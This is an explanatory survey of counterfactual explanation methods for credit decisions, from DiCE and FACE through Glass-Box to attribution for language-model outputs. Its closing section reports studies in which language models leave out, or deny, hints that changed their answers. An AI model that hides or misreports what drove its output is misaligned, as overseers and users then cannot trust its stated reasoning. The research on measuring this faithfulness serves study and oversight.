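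DiCE measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix of similarities between suggestions, where the similarity of each pair is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two suggestions, this is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so identical suggestions score 0. If the distance is the number of facts that differ, "longer history" and "lower utilisation" score 8/9, while "longer history" and "no delinquency and few inquiries" score 15/16. The diversity term can therefore bring up the third option, which a search for the closest change would miss.

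Some changes reverse the output only because of a quirk in the model. For example, an image classifier may give a different answer after pixel changes that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues point out that these "adversarial perturbations" are also counterfactuals. They give a person no useful information about the picture, because the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real ones.

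FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), which Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues proposed in *FACE* (2019), deals with this by using only real cases. It works in four steps:

1. Treat each past case as a point and link it to similar cases.
2. Make links cheap where there are many cases and expensive where there are few.
3. Remove links that the user rules out, such as those that lower a person's age.
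4. Find the cheapest path from the applicant to a case that the model approves.

The path ends at a real person's file and passes through the files of other people, each similar to the next. But one person may not be able to make the changes that separate these files. The data may well contain a series of applicants who are each a year younger than the last, though no applicant can get younger, so the third step matters as much as the others.

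Recent methods build in more of these limits. In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) combine hard constraints from experts with softer ones inferred from the data. They note that existing methods still propose changes such as altering a person's race to get a job offer. Another approach, described in *Counterfactual Training* (2026), is to train the model so that its counterfactuals are more realistic. This reduced the paper's measure of implausibility by around 10% on three tables of real data and did not change it significantly on two others.

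The largest recent comparison, by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) in *CEL*, tested 14 methods on 18 datasets. Most methods that explain individual decisions reached the desired output every time, but none was best on everything. DiCE changed the fewest features and CADEX made the smallest changes, but both produced less realistic cases. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which use a learned model of the data, almost always succeeded and produced realistic cases. AReS, which looks for general rules to cover everyone, succeeded for only 17% of people on census data.

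Whether a method finds a change that reverses the decision also depends on the data. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), Wachter's method often found no such change on one of two datasets. *PAR* (2026) found that more realistic changes are generally larger. In such tests, a change is "realistic" if the altered file resembles other files in the data. The tests in *CEL* did not measure whether the person in question could make the change.

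### Explaining a decision and advising the applicant

Recourse is advice on how to get a different decision next time. The same search can produce an explanation or recourse, but each needs different limits on which features can vary. "You would have had a better score if you were white" is useless as advice, yet it may be the most important thing a student could learn about the model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns that highlighting only what is easy to change can conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and mislead people into thinking that the outcome was under their control. A lender should therefore search once with every feature free to vary, to explain the decision, and again with the features the applicant cannot change held constant, to give advice.

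Wachter and colleagues treat the features as independent, and they defend this partly because people can use counterfactual explanations to look for errors in their data. The assumption is reasonable for that use, since correcting a wrong entry usually leaves the other entries unchanged. It is less reasonable when people use the explanations to decide how to act, because changing one feature in the world often changes others.

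Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that considers income and time in the current job, and tells an applicant to earn more. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job, their time in the job goes back to zero and the lender may refuse them again. If they wait for a raise, their income and time in the job both increase, so they need a smaller raise than the lender told them. An applicant who is told only about income has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

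Other assumptions are about how hard changes are to make. One lender might calculate from its data that $5,000 of income is equivalent to a year in the job, and another might calculate $10,000, so the two could recommend different changes to the same person. Neither calculation accounts for which change would be harder for that person. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance would lose a lot by following advice to stay in their current one. A lender could tailor its advice by collecting details about health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade the privacy of the people the advice was supposed to help.

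They also point out that advice may mislead people who only get part of the way to the target. Applicants who overshoot it could also end up worse off, since a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more. Loan decisions usually involve setting an interest rate as well as approving or rejecting the applicant, so a lender that chooses which counterfactual to show could pick the one that leads to its most profitable loan.

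Advice that works for one person may fail when many follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hiring model that favours applicants who have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree teaches people something, whereas GitHub activity is a sign of skill that free tools can fake by posting changes every day. If many applicants use these tools, the activity stops predicting skill, and the next version of the model will give it no weight.

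König and colleagues distinguish three kinds of suggestion:

- A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest change to the data that makes the model say yes.
- Causal recourse is the cheapest action a for which P(L̂ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t. L̂ is the model's decision, do(a) means that the person takes the action, with all its side effects, and t is the required probability of success.
- Improvement-focused recourse is the cheapest action for which P(L = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t, where L is whether the person really qualifies, for instance by being able to repay.

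They simulated what happens when people follow each kind of advice and the decision-maker refits the model on new data, a third of it from those people. In a college admission example, the acceptance rate of people who had followed the first two kinds of advice fell by nearly 80%. With improvement-focused advice, it did not change in any of the settings they tried. The experiment shows how badly advice can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately made signs of ability easier to change than its causes.

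Improvement-focused advice requires causal knowledge that lenders rarely have in full. König and colleagues also construct a theoretical case in which such advice fails. Rejected job applicants earn a degree but still lack an unrecorded quality that the job needs. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the data, the updated model rejects everyone with their profile, including people who had the degree from the start.

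### When the lender updates the model

Lenders retrain their models regularly, and an applicant may need months to make the suggested changes. In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) computed changes that would get applicants approved by one model. They then trained a new model of the same type on newer or corrected data and checked whether the same changes would still lead to approval. The table gives the share of changes from Wachter's method that failed under the new model.

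| Type of model | Bail decisions, 1978 data updated to 1980 | German credit, after data corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 24% |
| Small neural network | 91% | No changes found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 0% |

The figures follow no clear pattern, so a lender can't assume that its type of model is safe. It can't rely on accuracy either, because the logistic regression for bail was 94% accurate before the update and 95% after it, yet almost all of the advice failed. Using a causal model of the credit data did not solve the problem, since 96% of the resulting suggestions failed for the random forest.

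Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that smaller changes are more likely to fail because they leave the score closer to the cutoff. In the loan example, reducing utilisation lowers the score to 5.5. If retraining raised the points for a delinquency from 3 to 3.6, the score would be 6.1 and the lender would refuse again. Removing both the delinquency and the inquiries lowers the score to 4, which is a safer margin but takes two changes.

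Robust recourse builds in such a margin deliberately. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, start from the fact that many different models may fit the same data almost equally well. They look for the closest change that all of these models would approve. For a model that adds up weighted features, with higher scores being better, the condition is

θ·x′ − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the current model's score for the altered input x′, with weights θ, and t is the cutoff. The square root is the safety margin. It grows with ε, the most by which another model's fit to the data can be worse than the best model's for it still to be considered. H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change, so the margin is larger where the data leave the weights uncertain.

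On diabetes data, 98% of ElliCE's suggestions still worked after the researchers retrained a neural network several times, compared with 94%, 86% and 48% for three other methods designed for robustness. The test was strict, counting a suggestion only if it worked on every retrained model. But the models differed only in the random numbers used in training, whereas Rawal and colleagues changed the data, so the 98% is weak evidence that suggestions would still work after a recession. Turbal and colleagues also proved that, for linear models, a larger margin always requires a larger change. An applicant may be better off with advice that has a one in ten chance of failing than with advice that takes an extra year to follow.

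A lender can avoid much of this by approving applicants who make the changes it recommended, even if its model has changed in the meantime. Barocas and colleagues describe a proposal from Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise to do so. In its letter, the lender could make this promise for, say, a year. It would then bear the cost if applicants made the changes without becoming more likely to repay, which would give it a reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely.

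## Letting people question a decision: Sokol and Flach's Glass-Box

A refusal letter covers only the questions the lender expected. The applicant may also want to know whether the late payment mattered, or what would have got the loan approved without a longer credit history. In 2018 Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, computer scientists at the University of Bristol, demonstrated Glass-Box, a prototype that let people ask a loan model such questions in conversation. They explained their reasons in *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions* (2018) and described the system in *Glass-Box* (2018).

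### Why they chose a conversation

Sokol and Flach argued that existing tools were too demanding for ordinary people. Graphs and interactive displays suit users who already know the software and the subject, and a picture can show only a few features at once. Everybody also got the same explanation, whatever they wanted to know. Miller had stressed in his review that people explain things by contrast and in conversation, so Sokol and Flach combined the two in a system that gives counterfactual explanations one at a time and lets users direct the conversation by asking questions. In a typical answer, a refused applicant learned that the lender would have approved the loan for a skilled employee instead of an unskilled one.

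Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box for people affected by decisions, "a lay audience rather than domain experts", but they thought it could also be useful to people who make or review decisions. A counterfactual explanation can show that a model contains an error, for example when a lower income turns a bad credit score into a good one. It can also show that the model is biased, for example when changing the person's gender has the same effect.

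Second, Sokol and Flach objected to treating a decision tree as its own explanation, as many researchers do because anyone can read off the conditions that led to an answer. In a big tree, they argued, this list is long and doesn't show which conditions determined the answer. The loan model has a small version of this problem. As a tree, it can test history first and utilisation second, so the path for an approved applicant might read "short history, low utilisation". Only the low utilisation helped, and the short history is listed because the tree tested it first.

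Two years later, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, distinguished between changing how an explanation is displayed and changing its content. Most interactive tools allow only the first. For example, a user can move a slider to redraw a graph but still gets the explanation that the designer chose. Glass-Box also lets users change the content by ruling features in or out.

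### The device

Glass-Box ran on a do-it-yourself voice assistant kit from Google, after a first version for Amazon's Alexa proved too restrictive. A web page showed the conversation as text and let people type instead of speaking. Glass-Box used a decision tree that Sokol and Flach had trained on a public set of German credit records, which label each borrower a good or bad risk.

At first, users had to give their details by voice. Even with only 13 facts to collect, this felt like an interrogation, so Sokol and Flach printed ten cards, each describing a fictional applicant. A visitor picked a card, scanned its code and took on that person's role. They could then correct a detail aloud, such as by giving their age as 27 instead of 45, before asking for the decision and challenging it.

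The conversation required a lot of manual preparation. Someone had to write a readable description of every feature and mark the ones, such as gender, on which a decision should not depend. A new dataset would need new descriptions and perhaps a retrained language component. Sokol and Flach concluded that the effort is worthwhile only if someone intends to deploy the system. Researchers who want to test explanations can instead run a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person stands in for the language software and may take only actions fixed in advance.

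### How Glass-Box finds an answer

The method reads its answers from the tree. A leaf is an endpoint of the tree, where it gives its decision.

1. Collect the conditions that the tree tests, such as "high utilisation" or "older than 25".
2. Describe every leaf by the conditions on the path that leads to it.
3. Find the applicant's leaf and compare it with each leaf that gives the other decision.
4. Count the differences, and rank the leaves from fewest to most.
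5. Turn the differences into a sentence.

The distance between two leaves a and b is

d(a, b) = Σ |aₖ − bₖ|

where aₖ is 1 if condition k is true on the path to leaf a and 0 if it is false. The sum covers only conditions that both paths test. By the rule that Sokol and Flach published, a feature that appears on one path and not on the other adds nothing.

Two leaves can be far apart in the drawing and still be close by this measure. The loan tree described earlier tests history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries in that order. Our applicant ends at the leaf "short history, high utilisation, delinquency", where the tree refuses the loan without testing inquiries. The leaf for a long history branches off at the first test, but the applicant can reach it with a single change, from a short history to a long one.

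The table compares the applicant's leaf with the three leaves that approve. A dash means that the path does not test the feature.

| Leaf | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Distance by the published rule | Changes the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's (refuse) | Short | High | Yes | – | | |
| Long history | Long | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Low utilisation | Short | Low | – | – | 1 | 1 |
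| No delinquency, few inquiries | Short | High | No | Few | 1 | 2 |

The last row is wrong for this applicant. Both paths test delinquency but require different values, so it counts as 1. Only the approving path tests inquiries, so that feature counts as 0. The explanation would be "had you had no late payment, you would have got the loan". But the applicant also has many inquiries, so removing the delinquency alone leads to a different refusing leaf, with a score of 6.5.

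Sokol and Flach do not discuss this case, which comes from applying their rule to the loan example. The rule correctly counts zero for a feature that only the applicant's path tests, because the approving leaf accepts any value of it. The count can be wrong when only the approving path tests the feature, because the applicant's value may fail that test. The mistake also depends on the order in which the tree tests features. If it tested inquiries first, the same applicant would hear that fewer inquiries were enough, which is also false.

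A simple remedy is for the system to make the suggested change in the applicant's own file and run the model again before presenting a candidate. Instead of comparing leaves, it can also count how many of the approving leaf's conditions the applicant fails, which gives 1, 1 and 2. The published descriptions do not mention such a check, though the software may have made one.

### Four questions about one refusal

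In 2018 a user could ask Glass-Box for the shortest explanation, one that avoided a certain feature, or the full list. By 2020 Sokol and Flach had described four kinds of question. The answers below are the ones the loan tree should give our applicant, assuming the system checks its candidates.

| Question | What the system looks for | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | The fewest changes that reverse the decision | A longer history, or lower utilisation |
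| "Why despite my short history?" | Changes that leave history alone | Lower utilisation |
| "Why given my late payment?" | Changes that include the late payment | No late payment and few inquiries together |
| "What if I had no late payment?" | The decision for a file that the user describes | Still a refusal |

Each time the user asks "Why?" again, Glass-Box gives the next explanation, and it reports when none are left. Users can also combine conditions. "Why given my late payment and despite my inquiries?" has no answer here, because every explanation that changes the delinquency also changes the inquiries.

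"Why despite?" is probably the most useful question for an applicant. It lets them exclude what they can't change, so the lender doesn't have to guess or collect details about their life. "Why given?" is for someone who is suspicious of a particular entry. The wording can be confusing at first, because "given" usually means holding something fixed, but here it means changing it. The unchecked rule would do the most harm with this question, because it leads straight to the faulty candidate.

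Users can catch a mistaken explanation by asking "What if?", but only if they think to ask. An applicant who hears that the late payment was decisive can ask what would happen without it. The application would still be refused, which shows that the explanation was wrong. Users can also ask "What if?" about a file that Glass-Box has just suggested. For instance, our applicant could start from the version with low utilisation and ask whether a second late payment or a longer history would change the decision.

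When several explanations are equally short, the system must choose which to give first. In the example, longer history and lower utilisation tie, and an applicant who stops after hearing about history may never learn that paying down a card would also have worked. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, called this choice an open question. Their later suggestions included preferring explanations based on more past cases, or asking users which changes matter to them.

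### Errors and bias in the credit models

The 2019 paper collected some answers from the German credit tree that say more about the model than about the applicant.

One fictional applicant had asked for 836 pounds. The model would sensibly have approved a request for 663 pounds or less, but it would also have approved one for between 883 and 1,285 pounds, so the applicant could have got the loan by asking for about 50 pounds more. Sokol and Flach note that decision trees often behave like this because nothing forces the risk to rise steadily with the amount. They add that whoever trains the model can easily miss the problem. A lender can prevent it by constraining the model, as the researchers at Wells Fargo did with late payments.

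Another applicant had a savings account with a small balance. The application would have been approved if the applicant had more than 100 pounds in savings, had no account, or had not disclosed it. An applicant who learned this could improve their chances by leaving the question blank. A reviewer would learn that the model treats missing information more favorably than modest savings.

In a third case, the outcome would have changed if the applicant had been a man instead of a woman. The records combine gender with marital status, but the answer covered single, married, separated, divorced and widowed men, so gender made the difference.

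The same paper used data from a competition run by FICO, an American credit-scoring company, where the task was to predict whether someone would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. In one example, the prediction would have changed from bad to good if the person had had 10 or fewer "satisfactory trades" instead of 20. A satisfactory trade is a credit account in good order, so having fewer should not help. The paper presents this as an ordinary explanation, without comment. If two specialists can pass over such an answer, an applicant may well take it as advice.

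Glass-Box also accepted the question "Is the decision fair?" It then looked for a counterfactual explanation that used a feature marked as protected, such as gender. If it found one, this showed that the model treated the person differently because of that feature. Finding none does not show that the model is fair, because it might still use gender for someone whose path through the tree is different, or rely on another feature correlated with gender. An auditor would have to ask the question about many applicants and also compare outcomes between groups.

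### What users made of it

Sokol and Flach planned to use the 2018 demonstration for a questionnaire study comparing their explanations with the plain decision tree. In 2020 they instead reported unstructured conversations with 6 experts at the conference and 11 visitors to a public research festival in Bristol. They approached only people who were interested in the device and willing to describe their experience. Such feedback can reveal problems with a prototype, but it can't show how well the explanations work.

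Most of these people enjoyed asking questions aloud. Some found the spoken answers slow or "clunky" and switched to reading them. Many were satisfied with the explanations and said their follow-up questions got them information that was missing from the first, standard answer. Others disliked being told that the system could not help with a query, or distrusted the idea of talking to a machine about such matters.

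The most common worry about Glass-Box was that people could not argue with it. They could correct a fact and see the result, but arguing that the decision was wrong, or that their case was more complicated than the file showed, had no effect. More fluent conversation would not solve this, because the system had no power to change a decision. To honour the GDPR's right to human intervention, a lender would need to connect the conversation to somebody who can overrule the model. Sokol and Flach proposed a more limited improvement, a formal dialogue in which the system translates a person's objections into conditions for the next explanation. The dialogue could also include questions to find out what the person had misunderstood, and end with a summary like a court transcript.

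Sokol and Flach also saw people apply an explanation to other, similar applicants. A loan officer might do this by holding high utilisation against a customer with a long history. They suggest stating which cases each explanation covers. The path to the applicant's leaf would do that here, because its conditions are sufficient for refusal.

No controlled study of Glass-Box itself appears to have followed. The closest is *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an online experiment with 200 people in Britain by Xuan, Small and colleagues, including Sokol. It made roughly the comparison that Sokol and Flach had planned, but participants read written explanations of health predictions and could not ask questions. They saw four kinds of explanation, including a counterfactual statement and the model's own structure, which was either a decision tree or a formula. For each one, they judged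 two claims as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the claims.

On claims that could be confirmed or refuted from the explanation, participants were right 53% of the time with counterfactual statements and 50% with the model's structure, a difference too small to be meaningful. Guessing among the three answers would get 33%. This supports the view that seeing a decision tree isn't enough to understand its decisions, especially since these trees used only three features. It doesn't support the idea that a single counterfactual statement explains them better.

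The open claim for counterfactuals was that the features in the statement were the most important ones. Only 39% of participants recognised that they couldn't tell whether this was true, though this was significantly better than for the other three kinds of explanation. Participants were also less likely to find the counterfactual statements detailed enough. Letting them ask follow-up questions might have helped with both problems, but Xuan and colleagues did not test that.

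### What the answers give away

Every counterfactual explanation reveals something about the model. A Glass-Box explanation that being older than 25 would have changed the decision discloses an exact threshold from the tree, and a long explanation can disclose several. With enough answers, someone could copy part of a model that the lender regards as a trade secret, or work out how to get approved without becoming less of a risk. Letting users ask about any file makes both easier.

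A lender can limit how many explanations a person gets, or blur the numbers, for example by answering "slightly older". Sokol and Flach recommend weighing openness against security from the start. Blurred numbers are less useful to honest applicants, who need to know how much lower their utilisation has to be. Limiting the number of questions seems better when people are asking about their own file, since few of them will need hundreds of answers.

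### A fact sheet for Glass-Box

Someone choosing between explanation methods has to find such strengths and weaknesses in scattered papers. To put them in one place, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, proposed a standard form with 36 entries under five headings:

- functional: which models and data the method works with;
- operational: how people use it and what they need to know;
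- usability: whether the explanations suit the people who receive them;
- safety: what the method gives away and whether its answers are consistent;
- validation: how anyone has tested it.

They completed the form for LIME. The table compares some of those entries with the corresponding ones for Glass-Box, which were compiled from the papers about it.

| Entry | Glass-Box | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable models | Decision trees, and with some adaptation other rule-based models | Any |
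| Relation to the model | Ante-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Scope | One prediction | One prediction |
| Audience | Lay people | For tables, people who know the subject |
| Interaction | A dialogue in which the user can rule features in or out | None |
| Actionability | Names changes that would reverse the decision, but not their side effects in the world | No direct guidance |
| Parsimony | Shortest explanation first, though some spoken answers ran long | For tables, selects a few features |
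| Information leakage | Exact thresholds | Little, apart from the ranges into which it sorts numbers |
| Consistency | The same set of answers as long as the tree stays the same | Answers can vary between runs |
| Validation | Informal feedback from 17 people | Three user studies and some simulations |

Neither method is better in every row, and some of the goals conflict. Precise thresholds make advice easier to follow but also make the model easier to copy. Glass-Box uses the structure of a particular model, which a method that works with any model can't do. Sokol and Flach later planned to get around this limit by letting people question a surrogate tree, the kind of model that LIMEtree fits.

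The form's entry on soundness, its term for faithfulness, deserves more scepticism. Sokol and Flach say soundness does not apply to ante-hoc methods, because the prediction and the explanation come from the same model, and they describe Glass-Box's explanations as always truthful to the tree. But the faulty candidate in the loan example was also read directly from the tree. A procedure for extracting explanations from a transparent model can still produce wrong ones, so whoever fills in the form should test soundness for these methods too.

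The form has other limits. The people who design a method are expected to complete it themselves, and they have reasons to assess their own work generously. Many entries also call for judgement rather than measurement. The form works best as a checklist, since an empty line under "validation" is hard to overlook.

### Conversations with language models

Glass-Box could handle only the types of question its designers had foreseen. Language models removed much of that restriction. TalkToModel, published by Slack and colleagues in 2023, let people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language, and most participants in its evaluation preferred it to a conventional display. Early studies of such systems also found that people answered questions about the model faster and trusted it more.

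The largest test on loan decisions is by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* They asked 306 people to judge whether ten applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, participants first decided alone, then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their minds. One group got only the advice. The other groups could also consult five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactual explanations and "What if?" queries. Each of these groups used a different interface: a dashboard, a scripted chat with buttons, a similar chat that referred back to the participant's own reasons, or a free-form chat with GPT-4, which called up the explanations and put them into words.

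| Group | Correct decisions | Final decision agreed with the AI | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 |
| Scripted chat using the participant's reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 |

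The differences in correct decisions were not statistically significant. The fourth column shows that all the groups with explanations gave up correct answers more often than the group without any. The GPT-4 group did so most often, and significantly more often than the dashboard group. This overreliance occurred even though the language model was passing on the output of standard explanation methods. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding, which fits the data, but they did not test this directly.

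They report in their abstract that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the planned test showed no such effect. On the one objective measure, the GPT-4 group did worse than everyone else who had explanations. However, this measure compares the three features that participants named as most important for their own decision with SHAP's ranking for the model, so a person who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low mark.

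In a smaller experiment, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) controlled for the advantage of having an explanation by giving all 42 participants the same graphs of a model that predicted hourly bike rentals. They had trained the model on too little data, so it made systematic mistakes that an attentive person could notice. The experiment compared help from a language model that could query the prediction model with help from a fixed page of written questions and answers. Participants practised with this help, then made predictions and answered questions about the model without it.

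| | Language model chat | Written questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Correct answers about how the model works | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 120.6, but the study had no group without help, so we can't tell whether the help contributed. Participants also made little use of it. Kruschel and colleagues present the results as preliminary and do not expect a larger sample to change them much. With so few participants, though, the study could have detected only a large effect. The written page was also a strong baseline, since its entries came from questions that people had asked in earlier trials. A lender that already knows what most applicants ask could write a similar page at little cost.

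Studies that ask people for their opinions have much more favourable results. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, people rated explanations written by language models above highlighted words on all six scales, with the largest gains in satisfaction and understandability. The comparison did not involve a dialogue, and ratings like these measure plausibility. This matters because, in the experiment by He and colleagues, the most fluent explanations were associated with the most overreliance.

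The participants in the loan experiment played the lender. Glass-Box was for applicants, who have no advice to follow or resist and want to find out whether their file contains an error or what to change. To test directly whether it helps them, researchers could give people a mock refusal based on a file with one false entry. Half would question the model and the rest would read a letter. The researchers would then count how many in each group find the false entry and can tell whether correcting it would get them the loan.

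## Explaining what a language model wrote

A loan officer might paste an applicant's file into a chatbot and ask what to do, instead of running a scorecard. Suppose the chatbot recommends refusing the loan and says the late payment was the deciding factor. The officer may want to know whether that is true, but the methods for explaining a score don't apply directly to a paragraph.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text it uses for the next step. A page-long answer takes hundreds of these steps, many of which affect only the wording.

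A language model's input is also made of words. The loan model took four facts as input, each either on or off, but a prompt, meaning everything a language model receives before it answers, may run to many pages and repeat the same fact in several places. A language model will also give its own reasons when asked, but these can be plausible without being faithful.

An explainer can trace a language model's answer to passages in the prompt, ask the model to explain the answer, or examine the model's internal activity.

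### Tracing an answer to passages in the prompt

If a passage led to an answer, removing the passage should make the answer less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this idea into a method:

1. Divide the material in the prompt into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make random versions of the prompt, each with about half of the sources missing.
3. For each version, compute the probability that the model would write the original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer, so this step is fast.
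4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds.
5. Fit a linear surrogate model that predicts the log-odds from which sources are present.
6. Use each source's coefficient as its score.

In symbols, the surrogate is

log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + Σ wⱼvⱼ

where vⱼ is 1 if source j is present and 0 if it is missing, f(v) is the probability of the original answer, wⱼ is the source's score and b is a constant. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To explain a single statement, the explainer multiplies only that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place.

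This is close to LIME with sentences as the parts and an unlimited neighbourhood, so it treats combinations of facts the same way. Suppose the applicant's file has one sentence for each of the four facts, and the log-odds that the chatbot recommends refusal equal the loan score minus the cutoff of 6. No real chatbot is this simple, but the formula lets us compare the methods.

| Sentence removed | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal | ContextCite score of that sentence |
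|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 97% | |
| Short history | −0.5 | 38% | 2 |
| High utilisation | −0.5 | 38% | 2 |
| Late payment | 0.5 | 62% | 3 |
| Many inquiries | 1 | 73% | 2.5 |

ContextCite's ranking is an average over many altered files, as with LIME's widest neighbourhood. The late payment has the highest score, which seems to confirm the chatbot's account, but in this file approval becomes more likely only when the sentence about history or the one about utilisation is removed. An officer asking about this file should therefore remove the sentences one at a time.

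That approach fails when the file states the same fact twice, just as it failed for Shanklin and colleagues' penalty, which either of two facts could trigger. If the late payment appears in both the credit report and the officer's notes, and either mention is enough to add the 3 points, each mention scores zero. ContextCite would give each mention 1.5, because some of its random versions of the file lack both.

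Deleting a sentence is also different from changing the fact it states. A chatbot might treat a file that doesn't mention late payments as incomplete rather than clean. To find out how a clean record would have changed the output, the officer should replace the sentence with "no late payments" instead of deleting it.

Scoring statements one at a time can also make part of the input seem less important than it is. Suppose the answer begins "The file shows a late payment" and ends "so I recommend refusal". When the explainer removes the late payment from the file and scores only the ending, the beginning of the answer still mentions the payment. The model can use that mention, so the removal seems to have very little effect. Scoring both statements together avoids this.

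ContextCite is practical for long prompts because most answers depend on only a few sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the answer's probability by a factor of at least two. Few sentences met this threshold, even in long texts, so they could use Lasso, the kind of regression LIME uses to select its parts. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 versions of the prompt were enough to fit a good surrogate for 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the effect.

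Later methods reduce the computation further. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing one source at a time, for example by using a smaller model to discard passages that hardly matter, but loses some accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the results of removals to learn how to turn a model's attention weights into scores for the sources. ContextCite itself needs the probability of a given text, which a customer of a commercial chatbot may be unable to get.

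These scores estimate which sources led a model to write a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish those from sources that support the statement, as an ordinary citation would. The two can differ when a model misreads a source. If the file says "no payment more than ten days late" and the chatbot writes that the applicant paid late, no sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite may still point to the misread one. If no source gets a sizeable score, the statement may have come from what the model learned in training. An officer who only wants to know whether a claim is correct can look for support in the file without ContextCite.

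### Testing the model's own account

A model can give its reasons before or after its answer. Reasoning that comes first, called chain-of-thought, becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can affect that answer. An explanation requested after the answer can't have affected it, because the model generates the explanation from a conversation that already includes the answer. Chain-of-thought may also have no effect if the model's internal activity already fixes the answer.

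Researchers usually test stated reasons by changing one fact:

1. Ask the model a question and record the answer.
2. Change one fact in the prompt, or add a hint, and ask again in a new conversation.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed in the direction of the hint.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases give the change as a reason.

Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends approval for 200 files. The bank adds the line "The branch manager expects a refusal" to each file, and the chatbot now recommends refusal for 60 of them. Its explanation mentions the manager's view in 24 of those 60 cases, so it disclosed the influence 40% of the time. The other 140 files are excluded because their recommendations didn't change.

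With 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 53%. Some of the answers might also have changed by chance. If asking again without the extra line reverses 6 of the 200 recommendations, around 6 of the 60 changes probably had nothing to do with the manager. The rate is then closer to 24 out of 54, or 44%.

Someone also has to decide what counts as mentioning the hint. "The manager expects a refusal, but I considered only the file" refers to the hint but denies its influence, so it shouldn't count. In many studies, another language model makes this judgement. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that rewording the judge's instructions changed the mention rates similarly for every model tested. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing percentages across studies.

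### What the hint experiments found

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 13 kinds of reasoning problems. In one condition, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. These biases in the prompt lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for answers that followed a bias, and only one mentioned it.

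The explanations changed to fit the new answers. In one problem, the model had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence. With a neutral prompt, it explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. With the biased prompt, it explained that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. Both explanations sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know the sport.

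Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering, do better but still omit a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, or the answer itself hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. For a hint that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

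The same study tested whether more training would solve the problem. Rewarding a model for correct answers on hard tasks at first made it disclose hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Reasoning that left out a hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model did more than omit a hint that had changed its answer: it wrote that it saw no hints in the question. The reasoning models tested in *Lie to Me* (2026) acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, and several hardly ever mentioned them in the answers. The study measured this gap by searching for keywords, so its exact size is uncertain. But many chatbots show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning,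 so their users would miss much of what the full reasoning contains.

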